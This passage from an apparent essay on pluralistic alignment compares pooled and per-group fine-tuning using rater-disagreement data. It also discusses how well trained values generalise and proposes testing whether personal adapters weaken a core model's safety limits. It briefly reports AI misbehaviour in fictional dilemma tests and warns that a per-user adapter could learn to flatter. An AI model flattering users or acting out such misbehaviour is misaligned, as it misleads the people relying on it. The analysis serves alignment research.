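Fixed limits also come from somebody's judgements. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers about gender. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The team then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO separately on each group's ratings, using equal amounts of data for the groups being compared, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers.

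Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the toxicity score. On emotional awareness, liberals' ratings produced scores 0.049 higher than conservatives', and White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants'. The makeup of a rating panel can therefore shift a model's behaviour, though these shifts were small. Raters also disagreed a good deal within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 on toxicity.

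The way the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. The next table shows how much each method lowered the toxicity score compared with the model before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

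Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers, and the raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement left only about 260 to train on. But the amount of data does not explain why averaging did so well, since averaging also leaves one rating per answer. An average reflects how strongly people object, which a majority vote discards.

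In this experiment, the most effective method trained one model on everyone's ratings, with no group-specific parameters. The experiment also measured toxicity by a single standard, GPT-4o-mini's. It did not test whether women, conservatives or Black participants found the resulting models better, so it provides more evidence about safety than about inclusion.

### Whether trained values carry over

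If personal adapters sit on top of a shared core, the core's limits have to hold in situations its training did not cover, including whatever the adapters add. Research at Anthropic gives mixed evidence on how well trained values generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

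Lindsey (December 2026) is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training generalize much further than others. For a shared core, explaining the reasons for a limit may work better than repeatedly training on examples of it.

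None of this work directly tests giving each group separate parameters. Ali and colleagues trained a separate model for each group but did not compare these models with a shared model that had group-specific heads or adapters. Kutasov and colleagues discuss how training affects a whole model, as does Lindsey, and the Model Spec describes behaviour without specifying which parameters produce it.

A direct test would start with a core model that has learned both safety limits and honesty. Researchers would add personal adapters trained on ordinary preferences, including those of people who dislike refusals, and ask every version the same dangerous and factual questions. If the limits weakened only in some adapters, they would know that personal training can override the core. The comparison should include one pooled adapter trained on the same total data, because any further training might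 weaken the limits. Checking a system like CUMA would be harder, since eight adapters allow 28 pairs in every layer, and the router can choose a new pair for each token.

### The case for pooling and the case for separating

Pooled training can erase minority preferences, but how much depends on how the developer prepares the labels. In the earlier example with three bakery answers, pooling everyone's individual labels ranked the cautious answer first, and nobody had ranked it last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this kind of pooling favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics object that it rewards blandness. If the developer instead replaces each pair's labels with the majority's choice, the ranking depends on how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. The blunt answer, which is the minority's last choice, then comes first because it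 beats each of the others by six votes to four.

Separation gives people with unusual tastes a model that fits them, if they supply enough data. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic argument. In its theory, several companies with their own aims offer chatbots, and each user picks the most useful one. The main assumption is that each user's interests are roughly a weighted mix, with no negative weights, of the companies' separate interests in that user. If companies can also treat users individually, competition leaves every user about as well off as they would be with a perfectly aligned chatbot that had only the information all the companies share.

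If each company must offer all users a single chatbot, the same condition allows an outcome in which the chatbots reveal nothing useful, because a company may withhold a fact from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. A new user with different interests can also ruin a shared chatbot for the others, which would not happen if each user had their own. The theory assumes that users can tell which chatbot serves them best, but someone who mistakes flattery for good advice would choose badly.

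Flattery is a risk in pooled models too, since most people like praise, but separate parameters could make it worse for the people most susceptible to it. If Omar always prefers answers that praise his plans, an adapter trained on his choices will learn to praise them, while a pooled model would also train on the choices of Ruth, who rejects such answers.

Giving groups their own parameters risks stereotyping. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which answer better suited a person with a given profile, and to provide the reward in one stage of training. Five researchers checked a sample of the judgements against cultural profiles from the World Values Survey, without giving their own preferences. A system could do well on both GPT-4o's judgements and the researchers' checks by giving each person the typical answer for their group. A 55-year-old Thai Buddhist who disagrees with most other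 Thai Buddhists would be worse off with such a system than with a model that had no information about them. Wang and colleagues warn about the same problem, and in their prompts they instruct the model not to infer an opinion from an identity.

Separate parameters can also make rules differ between users without anyone intending it. Suppose a group's feedback favours short, confident answers, and its adapter learns to leave out warnings. Two people could ask about the same medicine and get different safety advice because of their country or age. Neither would see the other's answer, so the difference could go unnoticed unless the developer compared the adapters on the same questions.
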